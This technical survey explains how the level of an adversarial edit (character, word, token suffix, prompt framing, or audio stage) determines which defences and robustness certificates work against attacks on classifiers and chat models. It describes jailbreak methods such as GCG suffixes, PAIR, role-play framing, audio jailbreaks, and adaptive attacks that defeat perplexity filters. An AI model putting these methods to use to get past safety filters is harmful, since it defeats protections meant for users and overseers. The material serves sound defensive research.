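# How the level of an adversarial change in text or audio determines which defences work

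## Levels of attack, types of defence and how success is measured

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to its input that leads to a wrong or forbidden output. A taxonomy of these attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction to something the attacker wants. Researchers had found adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004 and against neural networks for images by 2013. Images are easy to attack secretly because the value of every pixel can change by an amount too small to see. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attacker has to make edits that a human reader will notice but ignore, or edits that keep the meaning.

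Much recent work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chat model to answer a request its training should make it refuse. The user is the attacker and has to fool only the model, so the text can look as strange as the attacker wants, provided it still conveys the harmful request.

Every defence assumes something about what the attacker changes. A spelling corrector, for example, does not help against a correctly spelled request. The attack level, meaning the unit that the attacker edits, therefore partly determines which defences can work.

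### Four levels of change in text

Take the sentence "The film was good", on its way to a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

| Level | What the attacker edits | What the sentence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Single letters, spaces or symbols | The film was go od |
| Word | Whole words, swapped for others of similar meaning | The film was fine |
| Token | Nothing in the sentence; a computed string goes after it | The film was good, then a run of word fragments and stray punctuation |
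| Prompt | The framing of the whole text | In my short story, a woman leaves the cinema and tells a friend that the film was good |

Besides stray spaces, character-level attacks use typos, look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters. They are usually limited to a small number of edits. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting character-level adversarial attacks*, consider this an advantage because a few wrong letters usually leave the meaning intact. Word-level attacks are more likely to change it. Replacing "good" with "fine" in a review weakens the praise, so one could argue that the review's meaning has changed. Attackers usually use a separate model to check that the new word is similar in meaning, but for one method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite, more than half of the attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

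In a token-level suffix attack, a program searches for a string that makes the model produce the desired output when added after the request. The string it finds is usually gibberish. The best-known search method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), needs about 256,000 queries to produce a single suffix, according to *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

A prompt-level attack contains no odd string. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of defences around language models, defines a semantic jailbreak as a prompt that is fluent, ordinary text and has no short stretch whose removal would make the attack fail. Typical examples use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. An attacker can also split a request over several conversation turns, each harmless by itself.

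### Why one character can change several tokens

A language model usually works on tokens rather than letters. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and many are parts of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model looks up a vector for each number and computes with those vectors from then on.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers. They explain that the common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by merging the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols, then the next most frequent, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. One tokeniser may hold "dogs" as a single token where another has "dog" and "s", and a tokeniser built from messy web text may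 have an entry for "teh".

Most tokenisers also split the text at spaces first, and no token can span a split. So "go od" cannot become the token for "good". The model receives something like "go" followed by "od" and does not use the vector it learned for "good". A look-alike letter has the same effect. The Cyrillic "а" has a different character code from the Latin "a", so a word that contains it no longer matches the vocabulary entry for the normal spelling.

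In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the effect by corrupting text at matched rates, either substituting random characters or dropping whole words. The character noise altered the token sequence four to ten times as much. Dropping a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas changing a letter makes the tokeniser split the surrounding word again. However, for the same amount of token change, losing a content word disturbed the model's representation more than a respelling did. Both kinds of noise were random, whereas a real attacker chooses which characters or words to change.

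This fragility also hurts attackers who work with tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, note that one extra space between a request and an optimised suffix can produce quite different tokens, which often makes the attack fail. The kind of edit that breaks a review classifier can therefore stop a jailbreak, and one family of defences makes such edits on purpose.

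### Conflicting labels

Research groups use different names for the levels, and the differences can sometimes reverse what a result seems to show. Groups disagree about PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes a request and uses the target model's response to try again, often succeeding within twenty queries. Its inventors called the resulting prompt a prompt-level jailbreak, in a paper reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Robey and colleagues call PAIR a semantic attack. Pratap and colleagues class it with GCG as a token-level attack, arguing that such automated attacks leave a compact and statistically unusual payload.

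That last grouping is hard to defend, because the figure they cite for unusual statistics concerns GCG strings, and PAIR's fluent requests seem to pass the audit's own test for a semantic jailbreak. PAIR fits better at the prompt level. The grouping matters because, if a defence halves PAIR's success, a reader who follows the first usage will conclude that it helps against semantic attacks, while a reader who follows the audit will not.

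The word "token" has different meanings in different papers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mostly use "token-level attack" to mean one that replaces words. In the jailbreak literature the phrase usually means an attack that uses an optimised string, and in work on audio a token may stand for a short stretch of sound. The abbreviation ASR is ambiguous too, since it can mean either attack success rate or automatic speech recognition.

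### The path of a sound into a model

Digital audio starts as a waveform, a list of numbers that records air pressure thousands of times a second. A speech recogniser turns the waveform into a transcript, while an audio language model responds to the audio directly. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design of an audio language model, in which an encoder converts the waveform into a more compact representation, an adapter converts this into the format the language model requires, and the language model produces the answer.

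The encoder can output continuous vectors, which keep fine acoustic detail, or discrete codes, which lose some detail but have the same form as text tokens. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of discrete code. Speech tokens come from encoders trained on unlabelled speech and capture phonetic content and speaker traits. Codec tokens are designed to reconstruct the sound faithfully.

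A codec is a device that compresses sound and rebuilds it. *CodecBench* (2025) gives the standard anatomy: an encoder squeezes the audio into latent features, a quantiser converts those features into discrete codes, and a decoder reconstructs the audio. Many neural codecs quantise in rounds. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, set out the procedure. Call the encoder's output $r_1$. A first codebook, which is a learned list of reference vectors, supplies the entry $q_1$ nearest to $r_1$. The second codebook does the same for the remainder, and so on:

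$$r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

The decoder receives the sum of all the chosen entries. A few rounds produce a rough copy of the sound. More rounds make the copy closer, and it may then include whatever an attacker has hidden in the detail.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by where they enter this path. The earliest attacks change the wording before any sound exists, and are much like a text jailbreak read aloud. Others, at the next stage, alter the voice, which has no real counterpart in written text, through its accent, emotion or apparent age. Waveform attacks come later and make small numerical changes to the recorded samples, typically with a cap $\epsilon$ on how far any one sample may move. Ordinary effects such as reverberation or a pitch shift enter at the same point, but without any search for the worst case. The deepest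 attacks work on the codec latent, the speech tokens or the encoder's output. In one of them, researchers searched for a damaging sequence of speech tokens and then synthesised a recording from it.

A codec can also be used as a defence, placed in front of a speech recogniser to strip out detail. Its success depends on the attack being in the detail that the codec discards rather than in the codes that it keeps.

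### Five families of defence

Cleaning alters the input before the model receives it. Methods include spelling correction, removal of invisible characters, paraphrase and audio compression. They all depend on the attack being in a part of the input that is not needed to convey its meaning. Individual methods often depend on much stronger assumptions. For example, the word-recognition defences that Abad Rocamora and colleagues examined are designed for attacks that never insert or delete a space, which excludes changes such as "go od" for "good".

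Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the model's training data. The assumption is that future attacks will resemble the ones in training. Prescott and colleagues warn that the method typically helps only against changes within the range covered in training, and NIST adds that it usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

A detector leaves the input as it is and tries to flag it. One common signal is perplexity, a measure of how badly a reference language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

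$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the reference model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is high for gibberish and low for everyday prose. A perplexity filter therefore relies on attacks being statistically unusual, which is true of most GCG strings but, by definition, not of prompt-level attacks. Other detectors look for harmful intent, or for a drift towards it over a conversation, and rely on that intent being detectable.

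Randomised smoothing, or smoothing by vote, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority result, so ten copies require ten runs. SmoothLLM, built by Robey and colleagues, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each copy. It then checks which responses are jailbreaks and returns one that agrees with the majority. This works if the attack is more fragile than the request around it, so that random typos disable the adversarial suffix but leave a harmless question understandable.

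The fifth approach is to provide a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated size and type can alter the model's output. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the average output over the random copies must stay above a threshold for every possible attacked input within a set distance of the original. Many certificates rely on smoothing in this way because the defender knows the exact probabilities of the random changes and can calculate with them. The explicit assumption is that the attacker stays within the stated limits. How to measure the distance between two texts is a separate question, but a proof about a few substituted characters clearly does not cover a request placed inside a new story.

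### What the numbers measure

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attacked inputs}}$$

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but measuring the success of a jailbreak requires a judgement about whether the response is really harmful. Researchers search the response for a target phrase, ask another language model, train a classifier or ask people, and these methods all make mistakes. Robey and colleagues found that when heavy random edits had garbled a prompt, the target model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several automatic judges count that reply as a jailbreak. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. In some of Feng and colleagues' audio attacks, success means that any one of several candidate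 recordings works, so the rate is not comparable with one from a single attempt.

A defence that deleted every input would reduce attack success to zero, so researchers also report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked inputs. For chat models the corresponding worry is wrongful refusal, which Feng and colleagues measure as the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Undefended models also refuse some harmless requests, so the relevant figure is the increase over the rate without the defence.

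Speech recognition has its own measure, word error rate. It compares the transcript with what the speaker said:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. If "The film was good" is transcribed as "The film was wood", the word error rate is 25%. Enough inserted words can push the rate above 100%. Word error rate suits attacks that aim only to make the transcript wrong. It is a poor measure for attacks that aim to produce a particular false sentence, because a transcript can be badly wrong without being the one the attacker wanted.

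All of these figures depend on what the attacker knew. An attack is adaptive if it takes the defence into account. Prescott and colleagues express the difference for a recogniser $f$ with a codec $C$ in front of it. The non-adaptive attacker looks for a change that defeats $f$, and the codec is applied only at the test. The adaptive attacker looks for a change that defeats $f(C(\cdot))$. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how much the attacker knows about the model. Their non-adaptive attacker has full access to the recogniser but leaves the codec out of the search.

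NIST recommends adaptive tests because many defences have done well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Non-adaptive tests are still useful, though a failure is much more informative than a pass. Pratap and colleagues used publicly circulating prompts that were not tuned to any particular defence, and they argue that if a defence fails against these, its strength against cleverer attackers does not excuse the failure. Even a failed adaptive attack leaves some doubt about the defence, because Chen and colleagues point out that randomness can hinder the attacker's search while inputs that would defeat the model still exist.

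## What mathematical guarantees cover and what they leave out

What a certificate covers depends on how it measures the distance between two texts. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If $a'$ and $b'$ are the strings $a$ and $b$ without their first symbols, then

$$d(a,b)=\begin{cases}|a| & \text{if } b \text{ is empty}\\ |b| & \text{if } a \text{ is empty}\\ d(a',b') & \text{if the first symbols match}\\ 1+\min\{d(a',b),\ d(a,b'),\ d(a',b')\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

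Word substitution distance, a form of Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which two texts have different words. It allows only replacements, so it is undefined for texts of different lengths.

The symbols in a Levenshtein distance can be characters or whole words. The results for the review "The film was good" are quite different:

| New sentence | Character edits | Word edits | Word substitutions |
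|---|---|---|---|
| The film was fine | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The film was go od | 1 | 2 | No value |
| The film was not good | 4 | 1 | No value |

Proving that a model withstands any one-word change doesn't prove that it withstands any one-character change, or vice versa. For example, only the word-level proof covers changing "good" to "fine", and only the character-level proof covers changing it to "go od".

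Every certificate of this kind can also cover edits that change the correct label. In the table, "not good" is as far from the original as "fine" on both Levenshtein counts, but it reverses the review. A classifier with a certified radius of four characters around this sentence would have to label both versions positive, which would be wrong for "not good". A large certified radius therefore isn't always desirable on short texts.

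### Swaps from a fixed list of synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word of a text at once, each with a word from a fixed list of up to eight close neighbours. Under this rule, reviews in the standard IMDB film review dataset have a median of $10^{31}$ variants, too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation avoids testing each variant by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single texts.

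Suppose a toy classifier represents each word by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score $2a-b$, where a positive score means praise. Let "good" be (0.9, 0.2), "fine" (0.6, 0.1) and "great" (1.0, 0.5). The smallest box containing all three runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in $a$ and from 0.1 to 0.5 in $b$. The lowest score anywhere in the box is $2(0.6)-0.5=0.7$, which is positive, so no swap among these words can change the label.

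The bound of 0.7 is too pessimistic, since the worst real word, "fine", scores 1.1. The bound combines the $a$ of "fine" with the $b$ of "great", and no word has both. In a real network, each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges, so this gap can grow from layer to layer.

Jia and colleagues kept the gap between proven and actual robustness small by training their network to do well on the bound. Their best network had a certificate for 74.2% of test reviews, and its accuracy was 75.0% under an attack that searched for damaging combinations of synonyms, so the proof missed very few of the reviews on which the network was robust. The same design with ordinary training had certificates for only 0.1% of reviews. However, the robustly trained network was less accurate on unattacked reviews, at 81% compared with 89% for the ordinary network.

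Interval bounds work poorly on deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for them on BERT, a widely used transformer, because the intervals widen exponentially with depth. The paper's own smoothing-based method certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

Smoothing is attractive because the proof doesn't depend on the model's internals. *SAFER* (2020) applies it to synonyms by averaging the classifier's scores over many copies of the text with random synonym swaps. The proof shows that no permitted attack can change any class's average score by more than some amount $q$, so the label can't change if the winning class leads by more than $2q$.

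Random synonyms can still damage the text. According to the causal intervention paper, SAFER's noise connects many unrelated words, and its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it gained some robustness. Jia and colleagues had found a similar problem when they considered treating all neighbouring words as one. Because this also merged neighbours of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

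A more basic objection to all these proofs is that the attacker may not use the defender's list. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, point out that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonyms, although nothing restricts a real attacker to them. Their method limits how fast each output of the network can change with each input number, and they report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB. But the method also defines the allowed attacks by a set of near neighbours. Such a list would not normally include misspellings, and it cannot cover inserted words, which are not substitutions. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions as an open problem.

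### Hiding and deleting words at random

A defender can do without the list by hiding most of the text. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to models that rank search results, explains the reasoning. If the attacker has changed only a few words and the defender hides enough words at random, few of the changed words are likely to remain visible, and these usually can't fool the model. RanMASK, an earlier method for text classifiers, takes a vote over many such masked copies.

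The proof is short. Suppose the defender hides each word with probability $\beta$ and the attacker has replaced $d$ words. With probability $\beta^d$ all the replaced words are hidden, and then the masked copies of the original and the attacked text are identical. Only the remaining copies can differ. Let $p_A$ be the share of the vote that the correct class wins on the original text. The share on the attacked text, in the form that Chen and colleagues derive, satisfies

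$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1-\beta^d)$$

At 90% masking and five replaced words, $\beta^d$ is 0.59, so the correct class loses at most 0.41 of the vote. If it started with 0.95, it keeps at least 0.54 and still wins. With seven replaced words, even a unanimous vote could fall to 0.48, which is less than half, so the correct class is no longer guaranteed to win.

A useful radius therefore needs very heavy masking. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK on AG-News, a dataset of short news items sorted by topic. Raising the share of hidden words from 40% to 90% increased the median certified radius from one word to five and lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%. The average item has about 38 words, so at 90% masking the classifier usually sees around four, which is apparently often enough to identify the topic. Sentiment classification loses more accuracy, perhaps because a single "not"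 can decide the sentiment. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) found that 90% masking reduced accuracy on IMDB from 93.47% to 86.87%.

RanMASK counts word substitutions, and the new word can be anything, including a misspelling of the old one. Its certificate therefore covers any number of typos, as long as they affect at most $d$ words and don't add or remove spaces. It doesn't cover "go od", because the added space turns one word into two. RanMASK replaces each hidden word with a blank, so a text with an extra word still has an extra position after masking, and its masked copies never match those of the original. Huang and colleagues note that inserting a single word voids every certificate of this type.

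CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. A deleted word leaves no blank, so an inserted word can vanish without trace. Let $p$ be the probability of deleting each word, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up. If the attacker substitutes $r$ words, the winner loses at most $1-p^r$ and the runner-up gains at most the same amount. The winner stays ahead as long as

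$$\mu_1-\mu_2 \ge 2(1-p^r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

$$r=\left\lfloor \log_p\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds when the attacker can also insert and delete. Their experiments count edits in words separated by spaces, though the method would allow other units. Because they estimate the vote shares from a few thousand random copies, each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

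The lead $\mu_1-\mu_2$ can't exceed one, so the formula gives a radius of at most six words at 90% deletion and thirteen at 95%. On collections of spam email and unreliable news, the median radius at 90% deletion was six. At least half of those texts therefore had the largest certificate possible at that deletion rate, and a better classifier would not have increased it.

The best median across the five datasets was eight words, for news articles averaging 385 words. Clean accuracy on those articles was 92.07%, compared with 94.22% for the undefended model. The short-story framing of "The film was good" in the previous section adds fourteen words to a four-word sentence.

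### Certificates that count characters

Interval bounds can't handle character edits in general, because they require an input of fixed length and insertions and deletions change the length. Even with substitutions alone, if any character can replace any other at any position, the box around the permitted texts contains every text of that length.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid the box altogether. Their method, LipsLev, starts from the margin $g$, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. Suppose one character edit can change the margin by at most $G$, a number known as a Lipschitz constant. Then the certified radius is

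$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G}\right\rfloor$$

taking the smallest value over all rivals. With a margin of 2.5 and $G=1$, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the prediction survives.

To find $G$, they work out how much each layer can magnify a difference and multiply the results. Levenshtein distance applies to strings of symbols, but the inner layers handle sequences of vectors, so the calculation uses a related distance for those layers. Inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length to this distance. They also scale every layer during training so that none magnifies differences.

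On AG-News, the best network had 74.80% clean accuracy. LipsLev proved it robust to one character edit on 38.80% of the texts and to two edits on 13.93%. Checking every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of one text, showed that the network was robust on 62.07%. LipsLev therefore failed to verify more than a third of the texts that were robust to one edit. But it took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check, which wasn't feasible at two edits.

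The larger drawback is lower accuracy. CERT-ED's classifier, built on a pre-trained transformer, reached 93.33% accuracy on AG-News. LipsLev was tested on character-level networks with a single convolutional layer, and it can't yet be applied to a standard transformer. One obstacle is that nobody has bounded how much a one-character edit can change the tokeniser's output. Another is that the standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

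The same two edits show how the four certificates for classifiers differ:

| Certificate | Unit | Edits covered | "good" to "fine" | "good" to "go od" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Words | Swaps from a fixed list | Covered if "fine" is on the list | Not covered |
| RanMASK | Words | Any substitution | Needs radius 1 | Not covered |
| CERT-ED (Huang and colleagues) | Words | Substitutions, insertions, deletions | Needs radius 1 | Needs radius 2 |
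| LipsLev (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | Characters | Substitutions, insertions, deletions | Needs radius 4 | Needs radius 1 |

### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

Unlike the certificates above, Robey and colleagues' guarantee for SmoothLLM depends on how the attack behaves. They call an adversarial suffix $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when the altered suffix differs from the original in $k$ or more characters, measured by Hamming distance.

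Suppose SmoothLLM votes over $N$ altered copies, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single copy does not jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds when at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak it, which has probability

$$P(\text{defence succeeds})=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, the sum is about 0.994. With $\alpha=0.02$ it is about 0.0000007, or less than one in a million. Voting helps when a single copy usually stops the attack, but it makes matters worse when a single copy usually doesn't. (The audit by Pratap and colleagues calls $\alpha$ an escape probability, which could easily suggest the reverse of its meaning.)

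The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many of the random changes land in the suffix. The attacked prompts that Robey and colleagues collected for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, $\alpha$ is about 0.99. If it takes eight, $\alpha$ is about 0.78, and the defence still has a success rate of around 99% with ten copies.

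Robey and colleagues describe $k$-instability as a simplifying assumption. They support it with measurements of GCG suffixes, which mostly stopped working when a tenth of their characters were changed. Those measurements don't rule out a suffix that still works after larger changes.

A fluent request has no separate suffix to break, and a language model, like a human reader, can usually understand a story with a few typos in it. Pratap and colleagues treat a fluent request as the case where the adversarial part is nearly the whole prompt and $k$ is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM changes. Then $\alpha$ and the guaranteed success rate both fall towards zero.

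### Erase-and-Check and the added suffix

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use a simpler procedure called Erase-and-Check. A safety filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, until $d$ tokens have been erased. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

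The guarantee follows almost at once. Let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let the attacker add a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the erased versions removes exactly as many tokens as $s$ contains. What remains is $P$. The filter flags $P$, so the procedure rejects $P+s$. Averaged over a collection of harmful prompts, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Erase-and-Check}(P+s)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\text{filter}(P)]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ with } |s|\le d$$

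The proof holds however the attacker found the suffix and whatever it contains. It also lets researchers measure certified accuracy just by running the filter on ordinary harmful prompts. A filter built on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 such prompts, and a smaller classifier trained for the purpose caught all 120 in its test set.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker adds a suffix of bounded length, counted in tokens, and leaves the harmful request intact. Altering a word of the request breaks this condition, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original word. A role-play whose harmful meaning runs through the whole text also breaks it. Pratap and colleagues point out that no erased version of such a text equals a clean harmful prompt, so the theorem gives no protection. The quality of the guarantee also depends entirely on the filter. A filter that flagged everything, including harmless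 prompts, would get a perfect certificate. Kumar and colleagues found that the procedure accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts in suffix mode.

The procedure can cover more positions, but this takes more computation. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every block of up to $d$ tokens, which is manageable. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, it has to try every subset of up to $d$ tokens, and the number of subsets grows as $n^d$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. With the smaller classifier, checking for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and checking for six took 28 seconds.

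### The worst case for language models

A successful attack puts an upper limit on a system's robustness, and a certificate puts a lower limit on it. Chen and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by lowering the upper limit and raising the lower one.

The paper discussed above built a stronger suffix attack that searches against the complete defended system. It tested the attack on 50 harmful requests and counted a response as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase. A perplexity filter in front of Llama 3 blocked every attack when the search ignored the filter, but none when the search included it. Three other defences, which add protective text to the prompt, did no better. Across three models, the share of safe responses fell to 0% for every pair of model and defence except one, which kept 2%.

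Defences that randomly alter the input held up much better in the same test. SmoothLLM kept between 62% and 68%, and methods that mask or replace random tokens kept between 80% and 88%. Chen and colleagues think the randomness mostly hindered their search, since a 20-token suffix is long enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector.

Only a proof can then establish how robust a defence is. Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector that averages its verdict over many noisy copies of a request. Their proof uses no information about the detector except its average score $p_A$ on the original request. The guarantee is therefore the worst result that any detector with this score could give on the attacked input. For random masking, this gives the same inequality as before. Replacing tokens at random gives a bound at least as good for the same $p_A$. No proof that uses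 $p_A$ alone can give a better bound in either case.

The certified distances are short. With GPT-4o as the detector and random token replacement, the average was 2.02 token substitutions. A version that changes characters, as SmoothLLM does, reached 3.84 character substitutions. Both figures depend on flagging a request once its average score passes 0.000046, a very low threshold. Measuring such small averages took a million noisy copies per request. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the token certificates in several configurations with a threshold of 0.1, the average certified distance fell to zero.

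In another test, meant to resemble suffix attacks, they padded each request and applied the noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With Llama 3 as the detector, the average radius there was 6.41 token substitutions. This average does not guarantee protection against every six-token suffix, and the suffixes in their attacks were 20 tokens long. None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions.

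Better mathematics could extend these guarantees only so far, because a few edits can remove the harm from a request. If the danger lies in one action and one target, changing those two tokens can make the request harmless, and a correct detector would have to change its verdict. The correct radius is then at most one token. Chen and colleagues examined their 50 requests by hand and estimated an average limit of 2.12 tokens, just above the 2.02 they had certified for GPT-4o. The certificate is small here mainly because the requests are short. Erase-and-Check has no such limit. If a user adds a few words that make a harmful request harmless, the procedure will still reject it, because it finds the original request when it erases those words.

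For longer requests, the certificates fall well short of the estimated limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, that limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama 3 with random replacement reached only 6.62. Even an ideal detector could have reached no more than about 7.96 under the same noise, so most of the shortfall comes from the noise itself, which alters the few words that carry the harmful meaning as often as it alters any others.

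## Experiments with spelling correction and other character-level defences

The character-level certificates described above don't yet work on standard transformers such as BERT. A simpler defence is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built one and measured how much damage a single typo can do without it. Their attacker may add, drop or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but only in words of at least four letters and without changing the first or last letter. The attack program tries every permitted edit until one changes the predicted label.

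On short film reviews, one adversarial character edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a second lowered it to 24.6%. Human readers judged that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews still expressed the original sentiment. Adversarial training raised accuracy after one edit only to 47.0%.

### A word recogniser and its fallbacks

The defence is a small neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the correct form of each word. For each word it receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, but not their order. Swapping two inner letters, as in "beuatiful", therefore doesn't change the network's input. Dropping or adding an inner letter changes one count, and the network uses the rest of the word and the surrounding sentence to predict the original. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews that they had misspelled at random.

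The network can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary or a symbol for "unknown". It often marks rare words and names as unknown, which an attacker can exploit, so the defence needs a fallback. It can pass the word on as written, replace it with a neutral word ("a"), or use a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

| Fallback for unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy, one edit | BERT's accuracy, two edits |
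|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on as written | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Larger recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The larger recogniser made the fewest mistakes, yet the neutral word gave slightly better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with the quantity they call sensitivity. Take all $n$ permitted misspellings of a sentence, run each one through the recogniser, and let $u$ be the number of distinct inputs that then reach the classifier. Sensitivity is the average over sentences:

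$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u}{n}\right]$$

Suppose an attacker has 100 misspellings of "good", of which the recogniser restores 80 and marks 20 as unknown. If the recogniser passes those 20 on unchanged, BERT can receive 21 different inputs, so the sensitivity is 0.21. If it replaces all 20 with "a", BERT can receive only two, and the sensitivity falls to 0.02. The neutral word is usually wrong, but using the same one every time leaves the attacker fewer inputs to try.

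The evidence for this is clearer with a classifier that looks up whole words in a fixed vocabulary. Its accuracy after one edit was 63.2% when the recogniser passed unknown words on, and 59.6% with the larger and more accurate recogniser. The classifier already treats all unknown words alike, but the larger recogniser turned some of them back into many different words.

The neutral word can reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked examples from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) object more broadly in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that there is often no single correct form to restore. "Labor" and "labour" are both standard, and a corrector that removes dialect may remove information that the task needs.

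### Robust encodings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gave the attacker far more freedom by allowing one edit in every word at once. Under this rule, even the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 variants. A limited search among such variants reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 8.7%, or to 53.2% when the word recogniser processed the text first.

Their own defence replaces each word with a code that it shares with its likely typos. They sort the 100,000 most frequent English words into groups, each with its own code. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that isn't a possible typo of any listed word gets a symbol for "unknown". BERT then learns the task from the codes alone. If a word and all its typos have the same code, no permitted typo of that word can change BERT's input.

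The difficulty is that different words share typos. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt", so one of these words will have a typo with the wrong code unless both are in the same group. Merging every such pair would make the codes very stable, but it would also chain together words that have no typo in common, such as "at" and "about", and BERT could no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues merge groups only while this improves a weighted sum:

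$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

Stability (Stab) is higher when each frequent word's typos map to fewer codes. Fidelity (Fid) falls when several frequent words share a code. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight on fidelity relative to stability. With $\gamma=0$ the method merges all words that share a typo, and with $\gamma=1$ every word keeps its own code. The experiments use $\gamma=0.3$.

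A review in their film dataset has about $10^{97}$ variants on average, but for 66% of the reviews all variants have the same encoding, and most of the rest have only a few encodings. Jones and colleagues could therefore test every possible encoding of a review and report exact robustness, whereas the certificates in the previous section give only a lower limit. On the film reviews, accuracy was 83.1% without an attack and 80.7% in the worst case. Worst-case accuracy averaged 71.3% across six tasks. The main drawback was again lower accuracy on ordinary text, which averaged 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for normal BERT.

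### Tests without the assumed limits

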